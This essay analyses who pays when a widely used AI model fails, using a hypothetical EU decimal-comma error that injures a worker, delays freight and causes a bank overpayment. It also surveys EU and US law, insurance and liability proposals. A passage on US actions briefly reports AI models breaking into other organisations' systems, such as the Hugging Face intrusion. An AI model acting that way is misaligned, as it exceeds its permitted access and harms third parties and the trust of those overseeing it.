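Even a company with a good fallback will lose something when its model fails. Whether it can make someone else pay depends largely on the kind of loss, as an imaginary fault in the EU shows. In March 2027 a developer updates a model that thousands of companies use. Most European countries write decimals with a comma, and the new version sometimes drops it, so that 2,5 becomes 25. The mistake has three victims:

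- In a factory, the software on a hydraulic press uses the model to read work orders. It sets a clamp to 25 bar instead of 2.5, a part bursts, and a worker loses two fingers.
- A freight company's planning agent reads a load of 1,2 tonnes as 12 and books the wrong trucks. The shipper's goods arrive four days late.
- A bank's software reads invoices and prepares payments. It overpays the bank's suppliers by €3 million before anyone notices.

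| Victim | Whom to sue | Ground | What the victim must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | The maker of the press and the model's developer | Defective product | A defect, an injury and a causal link | Older machines may fall under older rules |
| Shipper | The freight company | Breach of contract | Late delivery and the loss it caused | Damages for delay are often very low |
| Bank | The software vendor | Breach of contract | A broken promise and the loss it caused | The contract caps damages |

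### The injured worker

An injured worker has the best claim, because manufacturers in the EU must pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law designed for physical goods and counts software as a product. According to its explanatory recitals, this includes software used through the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

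The maker of the press is liable for the whole machine, including any component it built in or allowed others to connect. The developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the press unsafe. If the developer is outside the EU, the worker can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

If the factory connected the model to the press without the maker's consent, and this substantially modified the press, the factory may itself count as the manufacturer. However, many countries restrict workers' suits against their employers and pay for workplace injuries through social insurance. The insurer may then take over the worker's claim against the other companies.

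Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. A press maker that lets a developer update the model inside its machines is therefore liable for defects those updates cause, even if it has never seen the updates.

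The worker still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, although the companies hold most of the evidence. Once the worker shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant records such as test results, while protecting trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, and a clamp applying ten times the requested pressure probably qualifies. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The companies can try to rebut each presumption.

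The claim against the press maker is stronger than the claim against the developer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A press that multiplies its pressure by ten fails that test, but a language model that makes a mistake may not, because people know that such models make mistakes. The developer could also blame the design of the press, which should have rejected any pressure above a safe limit. The developer might point to a warning against using the model for safety functions, though a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. A developer also escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence would probably fail here, because a simple test with decimal commas would have found the error.

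The result could be different if the model had only told a technician what pressure to set. Information is not a product under the directive, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old law that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. The developer could argue that a wrong number on a screen is just bad information, and the worker could reply that defective software produced it. The directive does not clearly settle this, which matters because companies often use models to advise people.

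If the press maker and the developer are both liable, the worker can collect the full amount from either, and no contract or national ceiling can reduce it. Suppose the worker wins €400,000 from the press maker, which then asks the developer to contribute. The ban on caps protects only the injured person, so a contract between the two companies could cap the developer's share and leave the press maker paying most of the €400,000.

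The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A press sold in 2024 would normally stay under the old rules, even though the accident happened in 2027. But a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An accidental error may not qualify. Unless product-safety law sets its own test, the change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also change the hazard or increase the risk.

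The worker's rights also depend on national law, because each country must write the directive into its own legislation. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported in November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Ireland said it would meet the 9 December deadline but had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A worker in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for some time.

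Great Britain still uses a 1987 law based on the old directive. In October the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but its final report isn't due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

The directive could also matter when a model becomes unavailable. According to its recitals, a product that relies on the internet could be defective if losing its connection makes it unsafe. By the same reasoning, the press maker might be liable if its machine became dangerous after the developer withdrew the model, even if the developer was entitled to withdraw it.

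### The shipper and the bank

The shipper and the bank can't claim under the European Union's directive, because it compensates only individuals, not companies. It also excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work, so even a self-employed trader who lost a day's income because of the same fault would get nothing under it.

The shipper would therefore sue the freight company for breach of contract. It would have to prove that the goods arrived after the agreed date and that the delay caused its loss, but not what went wrong inside the model. The amount it could recover is a bigger problem. If the freight company was the carrier on an international road journey, the CMR convention normally limits compensation for delay to the price of the transport. A shipper that paid €2,000 and lost an €80,000 order would recover at most €2,000.

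The shipper has no contract with the developer. English and German courts rarely allow a negligence claim for a purely financial loss. French courts are more open to such claims, but the shipper would have to prove that the developer was at fault.

The bank should first ask its suppliers to return the money, since they had no right to it. Suppose it recovers €2.4 million this way. It could sue its software vendor for the remaining €600,000 if the vendor had broken a promise, for example to process invoices with reasonable care. The vendor might respond that the contract required the bank to check payments before sending them. Business software contracts also commonly exclude lost profits and cap damages at about a year's fees. If the bank paid €120,000 a year, it would lose at least €480,000 under such a cap.

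An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. AI developers often offer to indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but much more rarely against losses caused by wrong answers. Some contracts require the customer to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the customer's use of the model.

### What the AI Act adds and what the EU dropped

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on each company in the supply chain, but it gives victims no right to compensation. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give useful information to companies that build on it. The provider of a high-risk AI system must manage its risks, ensure that the system keeps records and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system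 and monitor how it works. A deployer that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties.

In the example, only the press software is likely to be high-risk, and only if it performs a safety function. Planning trucks and reading invoices are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even for the press, the rules would come too late, because the EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Once these duties apply, they should also help victims. For example, if a press maker leaves out a legally required recording function, a court can presume that the press was defective.

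In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used these rules. But the proposal would not have created a new right to recover purely financial losses, so it would have given the shipper and the bank only limited help.

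The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Parliament debated the decision on 22 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm in the same way as other manufacturers. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted new rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Her argument is reasonable as far as preventing harm is concerned, but the Act does not decide who pays afterwards. The Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain, in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

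Italy has filled part of the gap with its own decree. Since 30 September 2026, its courts have been able to order disclosure of system logs and other evidence in any civil claim for damage caused by the use of AI, including a contract claim like the bank's. If the damage results from a breach of the AI Act, courts presume the causal link. According to Mondaq, a victim can also demand details of the defendant's liability insurance and sue the insurer directly. The decree makes claims easier to prove but creates no new strict (no-fault) liability.

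### Claims in the United States

An American worker would normally receive workers' compensation and, in exchange, could not sue the employer for negligence. The worker could still sue the press maker, the software vendor and the developer on two main grounds.

To win a negligence claim, the worker would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable injury. A product defect claim would not require proof of carelessness, but many states require proof that a safer design was feasible. That would be fairly easy to prove here, because the previous version of the model read decimal commas correctly. American courts have no general equivalent of the EU's new presumptions, but plaintiffs can usually demand extensive documents and testimony before trial.

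It is less certain that a model is a product at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no verdict. DT Next's *Product liability* mentions another suit, in which the widow of a man killed at Florida State University says the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. These cases could determine how courts treat harmful conversations, but a model that sets the pressure on a clamp raises different questions.

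The shipper and the bank would face much the same problem as in Europe. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to the contract between the parties, so the caps would usually apply.

Most of the recent government and civil actions concern models that broke into other organisations' systems. According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, in one week in late September and early October 2026 a California non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation became public, and California's attorney general announced a subpoena. Florida's attorney general also asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. The non-profit based its case on a state unfair-competition law, so even a victory might do little to clarify who pays when a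 routine update causes harm. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs' *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

State laws have settled a few points. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. Another California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the state attorney general can seek its penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so SB 53 would give the worker no compensation.

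An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. It puts responsibility on the deployer but doesn't specify who should pay for an injury or a wrong payment.

Congress may go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. An accidental error like the lost comma might not count as misuse.

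### How breadth changes responsibility

A press maker knows how much pressure its clamp can take but not how the model's developer tested the latest update, and the developer may not know that anyone uses the model to set a clamp. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only when different companies' technologies interact, so these risks may remain hidden until the system is in use. This is a particular problem for negligence claims, which depend on what a company could have foreseen.

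The developer can't test every use, but that only partly excuses it. Although it could not have predicted the injury at this factory, it could easily have predicted that European customers would give the model numbers with decimal commas. It would be fair to expect the developer to test abilities that many customers rely on, and the press maker to add a pressure limit in case the model still makes a mistake.

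Regulators may also miss the common cause. A workplace inspector would investigate the burst part, and a banking supervisor might ask about the overpayments, but probably no regulator would look into the late goods. Each event would seem isolated unless someone compared the model versions. The developer is in the best position to connect the events, but only if its customers report them.

Wide use also makes some precautions far more valuable. Suppose a similar fault would cost 5,000 customers $1 million each, or $5 billion in total, and the developer could run an extra $2 million test that reduces the chance of the fault by 0.1 percentage points. The test would prevent $5 million in losses on average, so the developer should run it. No single customer would pay for it, because it would save each one only $1,000 on average.

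Now suppose each contract caps damages at $100,000. The 5,000 customers could claim at most $500 million in total, a tenth of their losses, and would bear the other $4.5 billion themselves. The developer's average saving from the test would fall to $500,000, less than the test costs. The developer might still run the test to protect its reputation, but avoiding legal claims would no longer be enough to justify the expense.

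Without liability caps, a developer would have to charge all customers, even those who use the model only to draft emails, for the risk of very large claims. Caps also encourage customers to take their own precautions. But a cap that looks sensible in one contract can leave almost all of the loss uncompensated when thousands of customers suffer it together.

Removing the caps would not guarantee full payment either. If the developer had only $2 billion available, customers would get 40 cents for each dollar they lost. An injured worker's claim has no cap in the EU, but if the developer went bankrupt, the worker would compete with customers for the same money. The EU allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without using public money.

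### What insurers cover and exclude

Many insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover its mistakes even though the insurer never priced the risk. Insurers call this silent coverage. According to Trout and colleagues, it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, mostly through policies for cyber incidents, professional mistakes, directors' decisions and general liability. Policyholders may be covered without knowing it, or discover during a dispute that they are not.

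The press maker's liability insurance might pay the worker unless it excludes AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The shipper is worse off because standard cargo insurance excludes losses from delay. The bank might claim on a cyber policy, but some policies pay only after an attack or a system failure. If the model ran normally but got a number wrong, the insurer could argue that neither had happened.

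Some insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI errors, though the terms vary. Demand seems strong. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI. Over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, though that may still be less than the cover costs.

If insurers followed Trout and colleagues' advice to exclude failures at upstream model providers, they would not cover the case in which one faulty update affects 5,000 customers. But the exclusion would be hard to enforce without good records, because an insurer would have to show that the model dropped the comma, rather than the vendor's software losing it on the way to the clamp or the payment system.

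### Proposals for who should pay

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm from their models even without proof of carelessness. It has attracted unusually broad interest since the summer's intrusions. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The best argument for strict liability is that only the developer can correct a shared fault for every user. If it had to pay the full $5 billion in the example, it would have a financial reason to run the $2 million test.

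American law makes companies strictly liable for some especially dangerous activities. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because it creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can completely remove. DT Next compares a developer to a tiger's owner, who must pay for a bite however carefully the animal was guarded. It also notes that lawmakers once applied the same standard to early aircraft.

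The comparison suits an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than a model that misreads an invoice. American courts are also reluctant to use this category for common activities, which could exclude a model that thousands of ordinary businesses rely on. A plaintiff could reply that very few companies train such models, even if many use them.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises three practical objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could discourage open-source AI, and it could push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for every misuse of its model might decide it was safer to sell finished banking software than to let banks build their own. The open-source objection is serious too, because a developer can't update or monitor a copy that someone else has downloaded.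 Strict liability wouldn't help the shipper or the bank unless it also covered purely financial losses.

One advantage of holding the deployer liable is that the deployer knows what the model is doing and can choose safeguards to suit. A bank can require a second check on large payments, and a factory can ask for a pressure limit. The victim also knows whom to sue. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it, and the customer did not have to find out who had built the chatbot.

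A deployer can't inspect the model or stop a bad update from reaching other companies. If all the liability fell on deployers, 5,000 of them might each pay for similar tests while the developer skipped the one test that would have protected everyone. Sharing responsibility along the chain, as Reed and colleagues propose for regulated firms such as banks, is sensible in principle, but someone has to work out what each company knew and controlled.

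Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available even if the responsible company went bankrupt. It could also improve safety, since an insurer can charge careful companies less and refuse to cover reckless ones. Trout and colleagues point to American factories, where injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states clarified liability and required insurance for injured workers. Better technology also contributed to the fall.

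Faults that hit many companies at once are expensive to insure. Suppose 5,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, claims average $50 million a year and stay below $75 million in more than 999 years out of 1,000. An insurer could charge each company a little over $10,000, plus running costs. If one fault instead hits all of them in 1% of years, average claims are the same, but the insurer must be able to pay $5 billion. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the annual cost would rise by $400 million, or $80,000 per company.

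Sharing the risk among insurers around the world would lower this figure. A law requiring every company to buy full cover could still stop small companies from using the models. A requirement limited to bodily injury, or to the few large developers, would be easier to meet.

A public backstop would pay part of the losses that are too large for private insurers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments intervened. Agreeing on a backstop in advance could prevent a similar panic after an AI disaster. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain, so the $5 billion fault would not need a backstop. They intend it for disasters such as the collapse of critical infrastructure.

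If taxpayers covered the worst losses, developers would still keep the profits, which could make them less careful. The American scheme for nuclear power reduces this problem by requiring each operator to buy insurance and all operators to contribute after a serious accident. A similar scheme for frontier developers would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But with only three or four large contributors, the pool would be much smaller than the nuclear one unless each developer paid far more, and the developer that caused the disaster might be unable to pay its share.
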